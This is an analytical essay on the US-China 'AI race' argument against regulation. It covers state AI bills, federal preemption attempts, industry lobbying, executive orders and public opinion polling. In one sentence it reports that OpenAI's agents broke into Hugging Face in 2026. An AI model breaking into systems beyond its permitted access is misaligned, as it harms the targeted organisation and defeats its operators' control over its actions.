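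Some of Abiri's other examples aren't about stricter rules. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which companies try out new products under supervision, and it authorised participants 40 percent faster than usual. Companies that finished their tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but they may have been better companies to begin with. IBM reported that it cleared outside data 58 percent faster after adopting common standards, but that figure describes the company's own procedures. In the survey of institutional investors that Abiri presents as early evidence about AI regulation, the 57 percent who wanted clearer rules were talking about digital assets, which are largely cryptocurrencies.

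He relies most heavily on environmental law. He writes that a study pooling the results of 58 others confirms that environmental rules consistently drive innovation, though in his footnote he says only that the study found strict but flexible rules typically raise productivity. His main example is California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles, which he credits with producing Tesla.

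The comparison with AI is loose. California's rule created a market for a new kind of car, whereas a duty to test a model before release doesn't create demand for a new kind of model. Carmakers also had years to adapt, while the argument about China concerns delays of months. The environmental studies are good evidence that regulation doesn't have to ruin an industry, but they don't show how long a particular AI law would delay developers.

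Some evidence does suggest that regulation can hold companies back. Abiri concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, is a closer comparison because it covers software. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. The law professor Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, accepts that such laws impose costs on small companies, but she thinks Europe lags in technology mainly because of its shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration policy.

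Recent AI safety bills mostly exempt small companies. Utah's HB 286 applied only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, or arithmetic steps, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its heaviest duties applied to those earning at least $500 million a year. Publishing a safety plan costs a company of that size very little compared with training the model.

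The effect of a delay also depends on what it slows. If every new American model reached the public a month late, an American lead of five months in released products would fall to four months and stay there. The companies could work on their next models during the delay, and Chinese developers who learn from American releases would also have to wait. A rule that slowed research itself, such as a cap on the computing power used for training, could reduce the lead more because the loss would grow every year.

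So the second assumption is plausible for long approval processes and limits on research, but much less plausible for the requirements to publish and report that most state lawmakers have proposed for large developers.

### Whether speed without rules makes a country safer

The third assumption draws on the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who argued that a country much stronger than its rivals need not fight to get its way, and that the weaker ones would be foolish to attack it. Supporters of racing apply this argument to AI. Abiri replies that some dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons, spread across borders.

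Whether a rule improves security depends on what it requires. Requiring companies to protect their models from theft slows them somewhat but helps the country keep its lead, because a rival that steals a model can catch up at once. A ban on biased hiring software has little to do with national security. The claim that regulation would hand the lead to China is hardest to defend for rules on theft, hacking or weapons, because a government that drops such a rule to beat China may give up some of the security it hoped to gain.

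### The ten-year ban on state laws and later attempts

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Abiri reports that its supporters warned the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without the ban. Senator Ted Cruz had made a similar argument that month when he announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He said America should out-innovate China and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

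On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Given that margin, many senators who wanted to beat China must have decided the ban was not worth defending.

The administration and its allies kept trying to preempt state AI laws, which means overriding them with federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists most of the later attempts, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft.

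| Date | Attempt | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and bars states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money | Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued |
| February 2026 | The White House writes to a Utah Senate leader that it is "categorically opposed" to HB 286 | The bill died in the state Senate |
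| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress had not passed one |
| June 2026 | A bipartisan House draft proposes a three-year override of state laws | 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposes a statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws | Still a proposal |
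| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Its Democratic co-author now wants stricter state laws to survive |

The administration had more success pressuring individual states than asking Congress for a law. Its letter about the Utah bill called it "unfixable", and the part the press quoted did not mention China. Johnson did connect regulation to the race with China in a March speech to politicians and technology investors, according to Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race*. He said America would win the AI race if "government resists the siren song of control" and industry helped, and he asked for one national framework instead of a patchwork of state rules.

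On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, Johnson told NBC that the country needed "some guardrails" but must not lose its edge to China (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). In a CNN interview the same day, he warned that "China will overlap us" if the government stepped in (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*).

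Johnson also said that the companies disagreed about what the safeguards should be and that Congress knew less about AI than they did. Neither reason depends on competition with China. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted Congress to "take decisive action now" to slow development. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so from January Johnson will no longer decide what the House votes on.

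### Who makes the claim and what they gain

In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made AI companies test their most powerful models before releasing them. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer found the same argument in several later campaigns. Meta funds the American Edge Project, whose advertisements about the race ran on Facebook and television in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

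In its reply to a government consultation in March 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to justify every proposal, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules for training data. According to Abiri, the company also wrote that state laws could hurt American competitiveness and security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. In its own reply, Google asked for "federal pre-emption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models" (the most advanced models) and complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to risks.

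Companies that invoke the race with China stand to gain more than lighter regulation. Palantir and Scale AI both cited China when they pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI, and in the same period they won contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, says industry first used the race to resist rules, including a federal privacy law and a package of antitrust bills in 2022, and has more recently also used it to ask for subsidies and public investment. In 2019 it had already named the technology industry and the defence establishment as the loudest promoters of the arms race story.

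Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for work at RAND and CSET that helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on AI and China. The magazine accepts that some people who warn about China sincerely believe what they say. Their warnings could be true even if companies profit from them.

Companies also complain about conflicting requirements, an objection that doesn't depend on China. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example from Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. He cited online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do so. Small companies may leave a state if complying becomes too hard. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's HB 286, replied at the same event that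 states acted because Congress had not, and that even a three-year freeze "is a lifetime in AI".

Schruers's complaint is reasonable, but it supports uniform rules, not weak ones, and a strict national law would satisfy it. CCIA's estimate that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035 is less convincing, because $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which Broadband Breakfast notes is CCIA's own assumption.

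### Laws that passed anyway

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, so it is unclear how much the warnings about China influenced him. A year later he signed SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York has since passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and Illinois has banned AI systems from providing therapy. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA had asked him to veto it. In 2025 the House voted to stop states from enacting AI bills, but by CCIA's count they enacted 131 that year.

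The argument about China doesn't prevent AI laws, though it may affect how demanding they are. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required developers to test their models, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to disclose their practices. But lawmakers often weaken a bill after a veto, whatever the reason for it, so the argument about China may not explain the difference.

Fifteen months after OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership, it asked for a binding national framework with compulsory government tests before release, independent audits and whistleblower protections, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. On 9 September 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI repeated its call for mandatory national rules, Reuters reported.

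The Decoder suspects the motives are a mix of real concern and business interest. Mandatory tests are easier for rich companies to pass, and they could keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market. A national law might also replace the state laws that OpenAI disliked in 2025. Rivalry with China can give a company a reason to want regulation, as long as it is harder on competitors.

### Rules in China and delay in Europe

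When Trump cancelled Biden's order on AI safety, David Sacks complained that the order had burdened American companies without anyone asking whether China would do the same. "Obviously not", he added. But China's binding rules on generative AI had already been in force since August 2023. Companies that offer such services to the public must register their algorithms, pass security assessments and respect "core socialist values", as Abiri describes. New rules on AI that imitates human companions took effect in July 2026, and the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would switch off some custom agents in response.

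China's rules, however, differ considerably from American safety bills. They mainly restrict what public chatbots may say, and they place fewer limits on research. Beijing also dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft before the rules took effect. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar whom Abiri cites, thinks China's leniency may give its companies a short-term advantage. So Sacks was wrong that China would not regulate, but an American law requiring long safety tests could still burden companies in a way that China's rules do not.

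The European Union has postponed part of its strict AI law. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for some products. These dates come from The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's main stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

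Competition played a part too. The Commission had promised in 2025 to make Europe a global leader in AI and to lighten the burden on small companies. But Europeans worry about falling behind the United States as much as behind China, and Vice President Vance had told them in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. Fear of falling behind did not lead the EU to loosen every rule, since the same amendment banned AI-generated sexual images of children and of people who have not consented.

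### The order that followed Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The Trump administration, which had opposed most AI rules until then, began planning government tests of such models before release. Press reports suggested that an early draft of Trump's executive order on AI would have made the tests compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

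A May draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days for each review. iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* reports that Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony, saying he did not want to undermine America's position in its competition with China. On 2 June he signed a version under which the government asks companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for up to 30 days. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause stating that the order must not be read as permitting "mandatory governmental licensing".

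This order seems to have come from fear of cyberattacks rather than rivalry with China, since that fear started the work and the argument about China came up when Trump held the order back. His worry about losing the lead had some basis, because a 90-day review would have taken up around half of a six-month lead, but a review that companies could decline was a much smaller threat.

China may not have been Trump's only reason for delaying the order. *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that many AI companies preferred a shorter review, according to several people in the industry. He could have delayed it mainly to please them and cited China because that sounded better. After the signing, a White House spokesman praised the order for "cementing America's continued global dominance", so officials used the race both to explain the delay and to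 promote the signed order.

The agreement that followed the summer's security incidents was also voluntary. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. He called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit. State lawmakers had proposed making some of the same safeguards legally binding.

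### Rivalry as a reason for rules

Politicians who want to beat China have also called for a lot of regulation. Export controls are among the strictest rules that any American technology company faces, and the AI Now Institute notes that Nvidia and Oracle have lost a large market because of them. In November 2026 Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). One proposal would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Two months earlier, Johnson had cited China as a reason not to regulate AI companies.

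Business interests still influence chip export policy. The administration agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chips in December 2025, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. By May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. The push for tighter limits gained strength in November, after a scandal over Nvidia's links to a customer that allegedly helped get restricted chips into China. Nvidia has since said it will require some foreign cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

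People have also used the rivalry to argue for safety measures. In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic cited China's progress as a reason the government should be able to test any powerful model quickly, though it also asked for fewer barriers to deployment. When Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, presented a plan for AI legislation in 2023, he warned that the Chinese Communist Party could otherwise "set the rules of the game for AI".

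### How much of this race talk explains

Rules that would make American developers wait before a release, or let federal officials stop one, have fared worst. Requirements to publish safety plans have fared better, at least in the states. So have protections for children, which the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states and which Trump's own March framework included. The race framing has helped rules that keep chips and know-how from China, even when American companies lose sales.

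The Mythos order is the best evidence that race talk itself weakens rules, because Trump cited China as a reason on the day he postponed it. In most other cases, the argument about China came alongside heavy lobbying and a president who wants fewer regulations in many industries unrelated to AI. He might well have opposed these rules anyway. The argument is not enough on its own to prevent regulation, since state lawmakers, including some Republicans, heard the same warnings and still passed laws. Four months after the White House attacked Fiefia's bill, he unseated a state senator in a primary.

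The new Congress may help show whether earlier bills failed because of party politics or because of the race framing. Many Democrats also want to beat China. Senator Maria Cantwell said so at Cruz's hearing in 2025. According to Politico, whose report Lau and colleagues cite, Representative Lori Trahan may push ahead with a stronger FRONTIER Act in January without her Republican co-author. If a House full of members who talk about winning the race passes mandatory audits, it will look more likely that earlier bills failed because of one party and its donors than because of the framing. If Democrats start to drop the audits because of China, the framing will look more important.

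## What the public thinks and what framing experiments show

In September 2026, CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 American adults. Most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, yet they also generally wanted development to slow down, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). A person can hold both views, for instance by hoping that both countries slow down while the United States stays ahead. A member of Congress who quotes only one of these results will mislead people about what voters want.

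### Polls, forced choices and experiments

An ordinary poll asks everyone in a sample the same question and counts the answers. It can show how many people call American leadership in AI very important, but not what they would give up for it, because respondents can call many things very important without having to choose between them.

A forced-choice question reveals more about people's priorities because it makes them pick between two things they may both want, such as strict safety rules and a lead over China. However, the pollster words both options, and "a careful approach" will probably attract more people than "a delay", even if both describe the same law.

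In a survey experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into groups, show each group a different text and then ask everyone the same question. If the groups are large enough, they will be much alike in age, politics and other traits, including ones nobody measured. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the texts caused the difference.

Of these methods, only the survey experiment, which assigns frames at random, can show that a frame changes minds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of people who often hear about the race with China want faster AI development, against 40 percent of everyone else. The race talk may have persuaded them, or they may follow such news because they already worried about China. Random assignment rules out the second explanation. But a survey experiment measures people's answers a few minutes after they read something, whereas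 a real campaign goes on for months and its opponents reply.

### Zhang and Dafoe's experiment

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) reported an early experiment on how Americans react to arguments about an AI arms race. The result is now historical, since it was published almost four years before ChatGPT appeared. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund and the foundation Good Ventures funded the research.

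All 2,000 respondents first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning. The United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. A quarter of the respondents, the control group, read nothing more. The others also read one of three texts:

- The *stay-ahead* text reported that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI and work with American companies to keep ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a National Security Council official, who compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
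- The *war-risk* text warned that both countries might deploy military AI that they did not fully understand or control, and that this could cause catastrophic accidents, including nuclear escalation. It quoted Elon Musk, who called competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The *common-humanity* text gave the same warning word for word but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking instead. He feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, but thought that with proper management, researchers could "create AI for the good of the world".

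Everyone then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. Joint research and common safety standards were the examples of cooperation. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* gives the answers for each group, from which these totals follow:

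| Text | People | Agree with more military AI | Disagree | Agree with cooperation | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 510 | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| Stay ahead | 505 | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% | 18.5% |
| War risk | 493 | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% | 15.7% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% | 15.2% |

Only the war-risk text had a clear effect, and only on military spending. In the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on this experiment, Zhang and Dafoe wrote that the text lowered agreement with more spending by 27%. They cannot have meant percentage points, because the share who agreed was only 3.3 points lower than in the control group. The figure is closer to the fall in the average answer, which was about 31%, excluding people who answered "I don't know". That average fell from 0.62 to 0.43 on a scale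 from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). In the Center's *Executive summary*, they wrote that the text "slightly decreases" support, which is a better description.

Even this small effect may be partly due to chance. Zhang and Dafoe compared three texts with the control group on two statements, which makes six comparisons. If no text had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one statistically significant result at the usual threshold would be about one in four. It is also odd that the common-humanity text had no effect, since it gave the same warning about catastrophic accidents. Perhaps Musk's mention of a world war frightened people, or Hawking's hopeful ending reassured them.

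The experiment found no increase in support for military spending among people who read the stay-ahead text. But with around 500 people in each group, it could easily have missed a real change of less than about 6 percentage points in the share who agreed. The control group had also already read that an arms race was beginning, so the extra text may have added little new information.

That shared introduction limits what the experiment can show about the race framing, because everyone who read about Chinese and American AI also read about an arms race. Zhang and Dafoe therefore compared different arguments about a race, and their results don't show whether calling it a race changes anyone's opinion.

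Their most useful finding may be that support for building more military AI was almost unrelated to support for cooperating with China. The correlation between the answers was −0.05, where 0 would mean that the two were unrelated and −1 that support for one policy always went with opposition to the other. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation of −0.12 among people who read the war-risk text, which is still weak. Many Americans evidently saw no conflict between the two policies. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that people who warn about an arms race need to explain that one policy may get in the way of the other.

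### Later tests

A more recent experiment concerns rivalry but not the word "race". In a pilot study described in the 2025 conference poster *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, political scientists Zhang and Zu asked 199 Americans whether the government should encourage or restrict a technology. They randomly varied how advanced the technology was and what kind of country owned it. Foreign ownership lowered support by 0.58 points, about half of the typical spread in people's answers. In a second version of the analysis, the effect shrank to 0.39 points and was no longer statistically significant. Support barely changed with how advanced the technology was.

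With so few people, the true effect could be quite large or close to zero. Zhang and Zu planned a full study with 2,200 people each in the United States and China. If the result holds up, it will show that people are wary of a rival's technology, but they could still want their own country to develop AI slowly.

A much larger shift appears in an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a group that divides voters into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority". The group published the poll after the White House's 2022 "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which it feared would inspire laws restricting AI. At first, 66 percent of respondents preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States, and 19 percent preferred policies that allow it. After the pollsters raised the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, support for limits fell to 50 percent and support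 for allowing rapid development rose to 33 percent.

The pollsters asked the same people twice, so this was not an experiment. Some respondents may have guessed which answer the pollsters wanted the second time and given it. Others may have changed their answers because they had thought about the subject for longer. A control group asked the same question twice without the warning about China would have shown how much of the 16-point fall the warning caused.

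The poll still makes it plausible that the argument about China weakens support for limits, at least for a few minutes. It also suggests that the argument alone does not persuade most people, since limits remained ahead by 17 points even though the poll's sponsor wanted to show how to weaken support for them.

### Leadership at no cost

Americans generally like the idea of leading in AI, but how enthusiastic they seem depends on how the pollster groups the answers. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults from its American Life Panel, which RAND funded from its own income and philanthropic gifts. On a scale from 0 to 10, 37 percent gave American leadership in AI a 10, and 72 percent gave it at least a 6. RAND took this as a "resounding yes" on whether the public sees AI as a competition that the country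 must win.

The results look more modest in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34 percent said it was somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too important or not at all important.

The two surveys largely agree. In RAND's, about 45 percent chose a 9 or a 10, close to Pew's 43 percent. RAND gets its "resounding yes" by also counting everyone just above the middle of the scale. Neither survey asked what people would accept in exchange for leadership, so RAND goes too far when it concludes that Americans want winning the race to be a top national priority.

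Pew also found large differences by age and party. Leadership was extremely or very important to 56 percent of people aged 65 and over but 26 percent of those under 30, and to 54 percent of Republicans but 34 percent of Democrats, counting people who lean towards each party.

Competing with China ranks fairly low when pollsters list it with other goals. In a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the same survey, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly.

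The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and other creative workers, commissioned a poll that produced a similar ranking. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), published in March by the news site Semafor, reported that AI safeguards and copyright protection had more support than the view that America should lead China in technology. The coalition had an interest in this result because its members want protection from AI companies that threaten their jobs. The Associated Press poll had a similar result without that conflict of interest.

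### Who Americans think is ahead

Specialists put the best Chinese models some months behind the best American ones, but only 12 percent of Americans in Pew's survey thought the United States was more advanced in developing AI. Thirty-six percent thought China was more advanced, 18 percent thought the two were about equal, and 33 percent were not sure. Chatbot users were more likely than others to put the United States ahead, but only 16 percent of them did.

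This impression predates DeepSeek's success. In the 2019 report from the Center for the Governance of AI, 53 percent of respondents who rated China's AI research called it above average or the best in the world, compared with 46 percent of those who rated America's. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) covers a survey by the polling company Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, in which only 15 percent of Americans were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in a decade.

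People who think their country is behind may be more willing to take risks to catch up, but they may also give little weight to a warning that regulation will "hand" China a lead they think it already has. The polls don't show which reaction is more common.

### When voters have to choose

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by Swartz's polling firm, Change Research. When made to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if this meant potentially ceding the lead to China. Support was lower among Republicans than Democrats, but more Republicans supported stricter rules than opposed them.

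In a Change Research survey a year earlier, most voters supported stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally. Most also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's AI development. As in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, people supported two policies that politicians often present as alternatives, and this time most put safety first when they had to choose.

Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters. About 8 in 10 wanted a careful approach to manage potential risks to the United States, and 2 in 10 wanted rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, asked 1,040 people a similar question in June 2024. TIME reported that 75 percent of each party's voters chose a "careful controlled approach" over being first to get extremely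 powerful AI.

The wording probably explains part of these large majorities. Few people object to being careful, and the option in the Fox News poll included a benefit of care but no drawback. Respondents who thought careful development was also the best way to stay ahead of China had no way to say so. The Change Research question is the fairer test because it included the possible loss of the lead. Even so, respondents who thought China was already ahead could choose stricter rules without believing that the US would give up a lead.

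Smaller changes in wording may matter too. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans about the open letter that called for a six-month pause on some AI development, and between 58 and 61 percent supported a pause. YouGov's question said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. When the research group Rethink Priorities repeated the question with "some" in place of the number, support was 51 percent. The two surveys also used different samples, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

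### Opinion in China

Chinese respondents also favour regulating AI, though they worry about it less. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. Support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States.

They also ran a conjoint experiment, in which each respondent chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, Lundgren and Tallberg could work out how much each one affected people's choices.

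Across all seven countries, people chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference was strong in the United States and weaker in China. If Chinese people had no preference, a difference as large as the one found there would still turn up by chance about 7 times in 100, slightly more often than researchers usually accept.

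Chinese respondents preferred national regulation to international regulation, and Americans showed no clear preference, while people in the other five countries preferred international regulation. But the study did not ask about an agreement between the US and China, and someone who wants each country to write its own AI laws may still want the two governments to share safety research. None of the proposals mentioned a race or the consequences of falling behind, so the answers don't show how Chinese people would react to arguments about either.

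Corvino and Li (2024) asked more directly about cooperation in *Survey*, an article published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. In April 2024 they surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, many of whose graduates will go on to influential careers. About 85 percent thought the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 80 percent thought AI would do more good than harm. Only 17 percent worried that it could threaten the human race. Forty-three percent opposed a six-month worldwide pause on large AI systems, while 35 percent supported it.

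When Corvino and Li asked whether AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, 61 percent disagreed and 26 percent agreed. Most of those who disagreed probably thought cooperation was necessary, but some may have doubted that AI would be safe even with it.

Corvino and Li acknowledge that students at two elite universities in Beijing cannot represent the whole country. The survey was anonymous, but students had to give their IDs for the messaging service WeChat to receive a small payment, and some may have been afraid to criticise the government. This possibility matters most for the questions on regulation and on cooperation with America, because the most popular answer to both was also the government's position. Lundgren and Tallberg matched their Chinese sample to the population by age, gender and education, which makes it more representative but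 does not make people less cautious about what they tell a pollster.

Wording matters in China as well. Corvino and Li cite a survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a research organisation in Beijing, in which 27 percent supported a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In the same survey, 91 percent supported requiring an ethics, safety and governance framework for every large AI model used in social services. An American might conclude from the first figure alone that the Chinese public wants to race, and almost the opposite from the second.

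### What lawmakers can infer

American voters probably support stricter AI rules despite warnings about China. Polls by organisations with different interests agree on this, and Change Research found it even among Republicans. Politicians may underestimate this support because most legislators have high incomes, a good education and managerial or professional backgrounds. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in this group put less emphasis on safety than others did.

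But support for "stricter rules" is not support for a particular law, since the phrase could mean anything from a duty to publish a safety plan to a ban on training larger models. Voters are also split over who should oversee AI. In the Fox News poll, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress, so neither side in the dispute over state AI laws can claim a mandate from the poll.

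The polls also provide little evidence of how much AI matters to people when they vote. The Human Artistry Campaign called its subject a "vote-moving issue", but it was promoting its own cause. The Associated Press poll found that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, so the Democrats' victory in November is weak evidence that voters wanted AI regulation.

A rule's popularity does not show that it is wise. Most respondents have no special knowledge of how likely an AI catastrophe is or how many months of delay a testing law would cause, and a third told Pew they did not know which country was ahead. Lawmakers still have to judge those questions on the evidence.

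Americans who support caution at home may not support an agreement with Beijing. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, 74 percent of Americans, and 66 percent of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. The pollsters did not ask whether inspections would change respondents' minds.
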